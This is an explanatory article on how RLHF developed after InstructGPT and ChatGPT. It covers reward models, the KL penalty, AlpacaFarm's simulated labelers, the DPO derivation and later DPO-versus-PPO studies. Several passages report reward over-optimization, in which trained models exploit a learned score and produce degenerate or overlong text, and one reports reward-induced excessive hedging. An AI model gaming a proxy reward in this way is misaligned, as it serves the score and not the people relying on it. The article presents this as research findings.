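# How reinforcement learning from human feedback became an academic subject after InstructGPT and ChatGPT

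## What OpenAI's InstructGPT paper did and assumed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences as a numerical score, and the first model is then trained to score well. The method suits goals that people can recognize but can't write down as a formula, such as a good summary or a convincing backflip. In March 2022, OpenAI published InstructGPT, the version of RLHF that most later work starts from, and it used the same method for ChatGPT that November. Until then, RLHF was a specialists' technique. Within a few years, it was the subject of university courses, textbooks, workshops, theorems and criticism.

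From the late 2000s, academic researchers trained agents on human ratings and rankings, mostly on small problems, in work known as preference-based learning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the approach up to Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. OpenAI researchers then applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and to writing summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

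Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text from the internet. That isn't the same as doing what a user asks. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 carried on with three more story prompts of the same sort. The retrained model, which the team named InstructGPT, wrote the story. (They chose this prompt to show off the difference, though they didn't pick among the outputs.)

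### Demonstrations, reward model, PPO

The procedure has three steps. In the first, people write good answers to prompts. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, usually called labelers, through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 training prompts. They had also written most of the prompts, because few customers were sending GPT-3 plain instructions at the time. Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers, meaning that they continued its training on this small dataset so that it learned to reproduce what the labelers had written. The result was the supervised policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are pieces of text.

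In the second step, labelers only judged answers from the models. A labeler ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, and each ranking gave six to 36 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on these comparisons. It was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. They used the same reward model for policies of every size, partly because larger reward models trained less stably.

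Scores have to connect to choices somehow, and the connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one answer 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the labeler picks the first answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

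Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labelers' picks. For each pair, the loss is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave to the answer the labeler chose. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks the answer scored 1.2 and 1.31 if the labeler picks the other one. In the second case, the update pulls the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

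The formula assumes that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they also tend to prefer A to C, because a single number per answer can't express a cycle. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) still gives the same formula as the standard definition of RLHF and names this restriction as a reason to look for alternatives. The 73% can also be read in two ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the usual reading, a noisy labeler, in which one answer is better by the labeler's own standards but the labeler sometimes picks the other by mistake. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, a term that Ouyang and colleagues' loss lacks. But the formula fits just as well if nobody makes mistakes and 27% of people prefer the other answer.

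The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. PPO limits how far any one update can move the policy, which keeps training stable. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 rounds of this process on about 31,000 customer prompts, with the reward model scoring every answer in place of human labelers.

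A policy that chases a learned score will find answers that score well and read badly, so the objective includes a cost for drifting away from the starting point. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ that the policy has written, PPO maximizes the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy in training assigns to the answer, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the supervised model it started from. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02.

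The coefficient of 0.02 is small, but the penalty adds up over the length of an answer. Suppose the trained policy makes every token in a 100-token answer twice as likely as the supervised model did. The natural logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole answer is 100 × 0.693, or about 69, so the penalty is 0.02 × 69, or about 1.4 points of reward. That would more than cancel the one-point advantage in the example above.

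PPO alone made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by adding a term to the training objective for next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training text. Most of the reported results come from models trained with this term, and "InstructGPT" usually refers to them.

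### What labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. When GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt to make it follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, give or take 4 points. In the best-known result, labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3 with 175 billion, over a hundred times as many. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

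On tasks where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

What the preference figures show depends on who the labelers were. Labelers who had supplied training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. (This is unrelated to the 73% in the worked example. Two people who each independently chose the first answer with probability 0.73 would agree only about 61% of the time.) Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group who had produced no training data. These labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group, which is decent evidence that the model hadn't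 merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals. It's weaker evidence about people in general, since the new group came from the same two vendors.

A similar test on the reward model supports the same conclusion. The team split the labelers into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. Its accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out and 72.4% on the groups used in training.

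### Four working assumptions

As a general method, the recipe depends on four things being true, or true enough:

1. A labeler's choice shows what the labeler wants and can judge.
2. One reward model can stand for many people.
3. The KL penalty keeps optimization from going wrong.
4. Reinforcement learning on a separate reward model is needed.

Ouyang and colleagues don't set them out like this, and they hedge all four, in places quite heavily.

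The labelers' choices are hard to interpret, first because the labelers hadn't written the customers' prompts and had to guess what the customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong, and that the choices also reflected the written instructions, the fact that the labelers were paid, and who paid them.

In one of the paper's examples, InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and went through the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they caused this by telling labelers to reward epistemic humility (admitting what you don't know), which led the reward model to favor hedging. If they're right, the labelers were following a guideline when they compared answers, and they might not have wanted the hedging if they had asked the question themselves.

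The team generally told labelers to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, although some labelers used a translation service to handle simple instructions in unfamiliar languages. Early in the project, labelers also rated whether an output was potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They suggest that labelers could edit answers or write critiques instead of comparing outputs, and they don't defend comparisons as the best kind of feedback.

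The paper's longest set of concessions concerns whose preferences the model followed. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". That group included labelers, researchers and OpenAI's customers. The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the nineteen who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three quarters were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They had also chosen the labelers partly for agreeing with them, with an informal cutoff of 75% agreement both on rankings and on which texts counted as sensitive. The third group was the customers, whose prompts were used to train the model. For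 most of the project, they came from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" says that the labelers OpenAI hired, its researchers and its API customers are not necessarily the right source of preferences. It also says that training a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once is "impossible".

Some of this depends on who the labelers were, and a company could fix that by hiring differently. The reward model raises a separate problem because it gives each answer a single score, whoever the labelers are. To save money, the team had only one labeler judge most comparisons, so the data seldom show where labelers would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues write that when people disagree, following the average labeler may be undesirable. For example, when text mostly affects a minority group, one might want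 to give that group's judgments more weight. They suggest models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups, but note that such models could still affect everyone else.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* claims only that the technique can align a model to a particular reference group for a particular application. Anyone who uses a single reward model for a product with users worldwide is making a much broader claim.

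Ouyang and colleagues say they added the KL penalty to "mitigate" over-optimization, in which pushing the learned score higher lowers the real quality. Earlier work had shown why such a penalty was necessary. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a model trained without the penalty, on a test task with a simulated judge of sentiment, ended up writing strings like "easily easily easily!". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, optimizing against the reward model improved the summaries at first, then made them worse, and eventually higher scores went to summaries that people liked less.

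The penalty helped InstructGPT only at the right strength. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with $\beta$ at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. No strength tested eliminated the alignment tax. Losses on two reading comprehension tests remained even at 100 times the default, which is why the team needed the extra term with GPT-3's original training text. The paper shows only that a well-tuned penalty worked for these models over this amount of training. It gives no rule for choosing $\beta$ in advance and no guarantee that the penalty would still work under stronger optimization.

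The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the supervised policy of the same size in 73.4% of comparisons, so the second and third training steps together improved the model. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with plain GPT-3, prompted GPT-3, the supervised policy, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks. None of these baselines was trained on the labelers' comparisons. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of the comparisons from the value of PPO and a separate reward model, and it wasn't designed to. In their list of open questions, Ouyang and colleagues write that many other algorithms could use the same data, perhaps with better results, and mention simply training the model to imitate a subset of the compared answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced a year later, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model or a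 reinforcement learning loop.

### ChatGPT

The InstructGPT paper reached people who followed the field, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, reached the general public. In its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022), OpenAI explained that it had trained the chatbot with RLHF, using the same methods as InstructGPT but slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they ranked alternative replies. ChatGPT was free to use, and OpenAI asked for feedback.

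In its ChatGPT announcement, OpenAI also acknowledged faults that cast doubt on two of the four assumptions. ChatGPT was too wordy, which OpenAI attributed to trainers preferring longer answers that look more comprehensive and to "well-known over-optimization issues". It sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, which OpenAI found hard to fix partly because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to train against.

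This partly explains why the release drew in researchers who had never worked on RLHF. The product was free to try, and OpenAI had named the technique behind it. The open problems were also familiar to other disciplines: how to infer what people want from what they choose, how to combine the wishes of people who disagree, and what happens when you optimize a proxy. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he has kept online and Manning published in print in July 2026, Lambert credits ChatGPT with reviving interest in the method. He writes that early in 2023 RLHF received much of the attention given to post-training, meaning everything done to a language model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert is himself an example, having done his doctorate in robotics and built an RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT came out.

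Researchers new to the method could read how it worked but lacked access to key components. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that companies credited reward models with much of their systems' performance while almost nobody outside could examine one. Anyone could probe the finished chatbot, and many people did, but the company did not release the reward model, which represented the labelers' preferences as numbers.

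## How universities got the means to study RLHF

At the end of 2022, university groups that wanted to repeat the InstructGPT experiment lacked the reward model, money for labelers, a large language model whose parameters they could change, a set of comparisons to train on, and PPO code that worked on a model that large. OpenAI hadn't released InstructGPT's comparisons or training code. It offered GPT-3 through an API, which returned text but kept the parameters on the company's servers, so outsiders could prompt the model but couldn't run their own reinforcement learning on it.

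*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers outside OpenAI had only recently learned that text-davinci-003 was the only model in the company's instruction-following series trained with PPO. The earlier text-davinci-002 already worked well, and some researchers began to ask how much the reinforcement learning mattered.

In a March 2023 talk on reproducing ChatGPT, Lambert said that public datasets mostly served benchmarks, new comparisons were expensive, and nobody had openly released a model that followed instructions as well as GPT-3.5. He estimated that open models were about a year and a half behind closed ones, and repeated a rumor that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on annotation for ChatGPT. That July, he and a colleague from Toloka, a data-labeling company, gave a tutorial at ICML, a large machine learning conference. They wrote in the abstract that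 developers had mostly used RLHF "at a scale of compute and data curation that limits academic availability".

In March, he advised academics to study one module at a time, such as the reward model or the reinforcement learning algorithm. His list of questions included whether RLHF needed reinforcement learning at all.

### Data, weights and code

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, supplied the first large set of comparisons that people could use to train assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the work for which the company collected them. By the time of Lambert's talk, anyone could download them from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Each item has a prompt, two model responses, and a crowdworker's choice between them. According to *Constitutional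 AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, the company gathered the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. For harmlessness, it asked workers to write prompts likely to draw out a harmful response.

In April 2023, OpenAssistant, a project of the nonprofit LAION, released conversations produced by volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes the release as an effort to "democratize research" on alignment. Lambert, in *RLHF learning resources in 2024*, a reading list for his newsletter Interconnects, credits the data with the first wave of progress in open instruction tuning. Other groups followed quickly, and a year later *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) could compare 14 public preference datasets, ranging from about 7,000 pairs to 500,000. Anthropic's had 158,530. The preferences came from paid or volunteer labelers, votes on web forums, and language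 models used in place of human labelers.

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA to researchers in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. With the weights (the parameter values themselves), a university group could continue the training on its own machines. LLaMA wasn't the first open model. Lambert's talk also listed OPT, an earlier Meta model with up to 175 billion parameters, as well as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX. But researchers settled on LLaMA and its successors. Dubois and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter version, and nearly all the later experiments in this section use a descendant of LLaMA.

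The third gap was software. PPO on a language model means running several large networks at once, and small mistakes in the code can ruin a run without any obvious error. Hugging Face maintained a library named TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), and CarperAI maintained trlX, which its developers presented at a language-processing conference in 2023. In his 2024 list for Interconnects, Lambert described TRL's examples as usually light enough to run on a single graphics processor. He recommended trlX for its detailed logs on scaling up PPO, but noted that it was "kind of no longer supported". As some libraries lost support, others replaced them. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites trlX alongside OpenRLHF and several newer training systems.

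### AlpacaFarm

Even with free data and model weights, researchers needed people to judge new answers. A public dataset records which of two old answers a labeler preferred, but changing the training method produces answers that no one has compared. Dubois and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, measured what these judgments cost. They recruited 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time, and paid a median of $21 an hour. Ten thousand training comparisons cost $3,000, which many labs could afford. But evaluating each model on 805 test instructions cost another $242, so evaluating 50 variants would have cost about $12,000.

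AlpacaFarm replaces human labelers with language models. Dubois and colleagues prompted OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, to choose the better of two answers. With one well-designed prompt, GPT-4 matched the majority vote of three humans 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth human did (66%). But the single prompt was a poor substitute for people because its choices were too consistent.

Dubois and colleagues looked for over-optimization and found it with human labelers, but with a single GPT-4 judge, the models kept improving. A researcher who relied on that judge would have greatly overestimated how long a model can be optimized, and would also have picked the wrong method. Sampling 1,024 answers and keeping the best one looked much better than PPO with the GPT-4 judge, but the human data showed the reverse.

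AlpacaFarm made its simulated labelers noisier on purpose. It used 13 of them, built from different models, prompts and examples, and randomly flipped 25% of their choices in the training data. The average error of a held-out label against a majority vote was 0.35 for humans, 0.1 for a single GPT-4 prompt and 0.43 for the noisy pool. The pool was somewhat more erratic than people but much closer to them than the single prompt was. Training on its labels reproduced over-optimization, which the single prompt had not.

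The savings depend on which step you count. Human comparisons cost $300 per thousand. The training labels cost $6 per thousand, 50 times less, and the evaluation labels cost $12, 25 times less. (The introduction gives a factor of 45.)

To check whether cheap simulated labels led to the same conclusions as human ones, the team trained models with several methods on simulated labels and had simulated labelers judge the results. They then repeated the process with human labels and human judges. All the models started from LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. Each model's score is the percentage of test instructions on which judges preferred its answer to one from text-davinci-003.

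| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers, by reward model | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on such best answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further fine-tuning on preferred answers only | 36.6% | 37.9% |

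The simulator's main result was a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. That figure includes models the team hadn't trained, such as GPT-4 and the raw LLaMA, which are easy to rank. Without them, the correlation is 0.94. This number is less precise than it sounds, because it reflects only six methods with one neighboring pair swapped, the two supervised models. Still, the simulator correctly ordered the three methods that use a reward model, which were the ones researchers wanted to compare, and ranked them above the rest.

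The absolute scores transferred less well. When Dubois and colleagues had people judge the models' outputs, the PPO model trained on noisy simulated labels won 43% of the time, no better than the 44% of the supervised model it started from. The version trained on labels from a single consistent GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the version trained on human labels won 55%. They describe a trade-off in which training on a simulator that reproduces human inconsistency more faithfully gives a worse model. AlpacaFarm was for comparing methods, and a lab that wanted a good model would do better with consistent simulated labels than with noisy ones.

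Human judges in AlpacaFarm preferred its PPO model to text-davinci-003 55% of the time, compared with 53% for ChatGPT. But ChatGPT had been told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and both the human judges and the simulated labelers liked long answers. On a related test without the limit, ChatGPT scored 89% and the PPO model 44%. Dubois and colleagues also note that their validation was limited, in part because it used simple one-turn instructions, a single base model and a small pool of crowdworkers.

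The short training times were probably the most important result for universities. Most of the training methods took under two hours on one machine with eight A100 processors, then the standard data-center chips.

### Deriving direct preference optimization

Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone did not improve on the supervised model in AlpacaFarm, and Dubois and colleagues took this as a sign that a separate reward model might be important. But DPO, which has no separate reward model, tied with PPO at 46.8% in their simulation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), also at Stanford, had introduced DPO the same month in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

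DPO comes out of a few lines of algebra on InstructGPT's objective, the reward minus the KL penalty. Write $\pi$ for the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the starting model, which in InstructGPT was the supervised policy. PPO approaches the maximum by trial and error, but there is also an exact formula for the best policy:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

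The best policy, $\pi_r$, multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of all those products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_r$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi_r$ maximizes the objective.

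The two answers in the worked example scored 1.2 and 0.2. If they are the only possible answers, the starting model gives each a probability of 50%, and $\beta$ is 0.5, then the factors are $e^{2.4}$ and $e^{0.4}$, or about 11.0 and 1.5. $Z$ is therefore about 6.26, and the best policy gives the first answer a probability of 88% and the second 12%.

With real text nobody can calculate $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows around $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by turning the formula inside out, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

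$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable constant is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison. And the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. When you subtract one reward from the other, the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

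Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example, $0.5 \log(0.88/0.5)$ is about 0.28 and $0.5 \log(0.12/0.5)$ is about −0.72. These are the original scores of 1.2 and 0.2, each lowered by $\beta \log Z$, or 0.92. Their difference is still 1, so the predicted chance that the labeler picks the first answer is still 73%.

The last step is to stop treating the policy as the solution for some known reward and fit it to the labelers' choices directly. With $y_w$ for the answer the labeler chose and $y_l$ for the other one, the loss for a pair is

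$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters in training. This is the loss that OpenAI used to train its reward model, with the language model's own log-probability ratio in the place of the score. Hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Training begins with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so every ratio is 1 and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Each update then makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a bigger push on pairs the model currently gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

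They also prove that the substitution costs nothing in generality. Any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has a matching policy, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. (DPO therefore also inherits that model's way of merging labelers who disagree, which is close to a voting rule known as the Borda count.)

DPO needs less computing power than PPO, which keeps four networks running: the policy, the starting model, the reward model, and a value network that predicts the reward to make training less noisy. PPO also has to generate new answers token by token at every step, which is slow. DPO uses only the policy and the starting model, and it only has to compute the probabilities of answers already in the dataset. This resembles ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which language-processing groups already knew how to do. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal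 Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also describes PPO as sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters (the settings a researcher fixes before training), so a poor choice means another training run.

### Does RLHF need the reward model and PPO?

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. Human raters who compared DPO's summaries with PPO's preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

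This seemed to refute the assumption that RLHF needs reinforcement learning on a separate reward model. But the result depended on a comparison with PPO, and there are signs that the PPO baseline was weak. For the dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a PPO model that trlX's developers had trained on Anthropic's data. They couldn't find a prompt or setting that made it outperform a small base model with no preference training.

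DPO spread anyway. Ivison and colleagues name Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong open models trained with it, and by 2025 there was enough follow-up work for a survey, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. But the best-known products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, tried to explain this mismatch in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024).

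"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" argues that any policy PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO would never produce some of the policies that minimize it. In the paper's example, the starting model gives two of three possible answers a probability of 50% each and the third zero, and the only comparison in the data prefers the first answer to the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero. A policy that gives 10% to the first answer and 90% to the third therefore minimizes the loss, even though the data contains no comparison involving the third. PPO can't produce this policy because it multiplies each starting probability by some factor, and the third answer's starting probability is zero.

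The example is extreme, because a real language model gives every answer some probability, but it shows where the gap in the derivation is. DPO and PPO share an optimum when the reward is known for every answer, but the comparisons cover only a few. PPO samples answers from the policy during training, so its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy produces, while DPO's loss is computed only on the stored answers. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of an answer that the data didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23.

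In tests on real data, DPO was quite sensitive to the match between the model and the comparisons. When a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions was trained on a set of safety comparisons, 55.4% of its responses were rated safe with DPO and 99.5% with PPO. Fine-tuning the model first on safe responses from the same dataset raised DPO's share to 71.8%. Several rounds of iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers and a reward model labels them, raised it to 99.9%, though the responses were much less helpful than PPO's. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

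The methods differed most on programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO, and none after plain DPO, which produced meaningless fragments. These results are limited evidence about human feedback, because the reward for PPO came from running the programs against test cases, so there was no learned reward model to go wrong. The plain DPO model also collapsed, falling from 15.2% to zero, which may be due to that run as much as to the method.

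Xu and colleagues also explain why other people's PPO baselines did badly. On APPS, another programming benchmark, a standard PPO setup with 64 examples per update cut the same Code Llama model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages (how much better an answer did than the value network predicted) brought the rate back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly moving the KL penalty's reference point from the starting model toward the policy raised it to 44.4%. Someone who tried only the first setup would have concluded that PPO was harmful. Even the tuned setup did not improve a 7-billion-parameter model, the size most university groups were using.

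Ivison and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, thought that such comparisons covered too narrow a range of tasks. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on the same five labeled datasets and measured the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It was better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse at truthfulness (by 2.5).

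The choice of data made a much bigger difference. With DPO throughout, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the set of comparisons. The best set was UltraFeedback, in which a language model had rated each answer on several separate qualities. The worst came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote between two models' answers, and it mostly hurt safety. On UltraFeedback, DPO raised the supervised model's average from 56.8 to 61.0 and PPO raised it to 62.2, so DPO achieved nearly four-fifths of PPO's gain with a fraction of the computation. A larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, raised PPO's score to 62.8. Adding math and coding prompts to PPO training lowered the score by 0.4 points with the Llama 2 model and by 6.9 with a Llama 3 model.

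More recent work has mostly moved to hybrids. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, in which the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a new pair for the DPO loss. This method again needs a reward model and slow text generation, but not a value network. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which online methods beat DPO trained on fixed data, though it also defends further work on methods that use fixed data.

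Researchers agree less on why the hybrids perform better. Xu and colleagues attribute it to fresh answers, which keep the comparisons close to what the model currently writes. Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* and instead credits the explicit preference model that supplies the labels. If Zhang is right, researchers could train such a model once and run the rest of DPO with as little compute as before, as Zhang proposes.

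The theory still favors PPO in one respect. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. It also credits DPO with a less noisy loss that works on answers from any source.

A model can learn a good deal from preference comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop, contrary to what InstructGPT's example suggested. The assumption that both are needed is closer to right for those who want the best result and can afford it. The evidence that they improve results comes mostly from automated judges and benchmarks, and from models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* still repeats the 2023 finding that PPO does worse than DPO, more than a year after two careful studies had found the opposite.

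### Fully open post-training

Ivison and several coauthors went on to work on *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the most complete public account of post-training at the time. The release included nearly everything that outsiders had lacked in 2022. It has weights for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, saved after each stage of training so that anyone can measure what that stage contributed. It also has the reward model, the datasets for every stage, the training and evaluation code, and a tool for removing test questions from training data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues note that as of November 20, 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data.

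After pretraining, the recipe from Lambert and colleagues has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model earns a reward only if a program confirms that its answer is correct. The recipe leaves out PPO against a learned model of people's preferences, the central method of InstructGPT. This is a little surprising, since the team shared members with one that had just found PPO slightly better than DPO, but cost is a likely reason. The team did apply one lesson from the comparisons: it built the DPO data partly from the model's own current answers, compared with answers from other models.

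The saved stages of the largest model show the effect of each method. DPO raised its score on a test of chat quality from 30.4 to 49.8, but its score on a set of competition math problems fell from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR then raised the math score to 67.3. The model's average over all the tests, including safety, was 77.5 before DPO, 79.6 after it and 80.7 after RLVR, compared with 81.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The smallest Tülu 3 model scored 65.1, compared with 66.5 for Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model of similar size.

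By this point, the term "RLHF" described the subject only loosely. Ivison and colleagues prefer "learning from preferences" because the feedback doesn't always come from humans and the training doesn't always use reinforcement learning.

Compute remains an obstacle despite the free downloads. Ivison and colleagues cut their larger datasets to 60,908 examples because they lacked the compute to train on more, even with help from a Google program that gives researchers access to its chips. *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO to train an agent for long research tasks because reinforcement learning with live interaction cost too much. The researchers built about 21,000 preference pairs in advance, with a language model as the judge.

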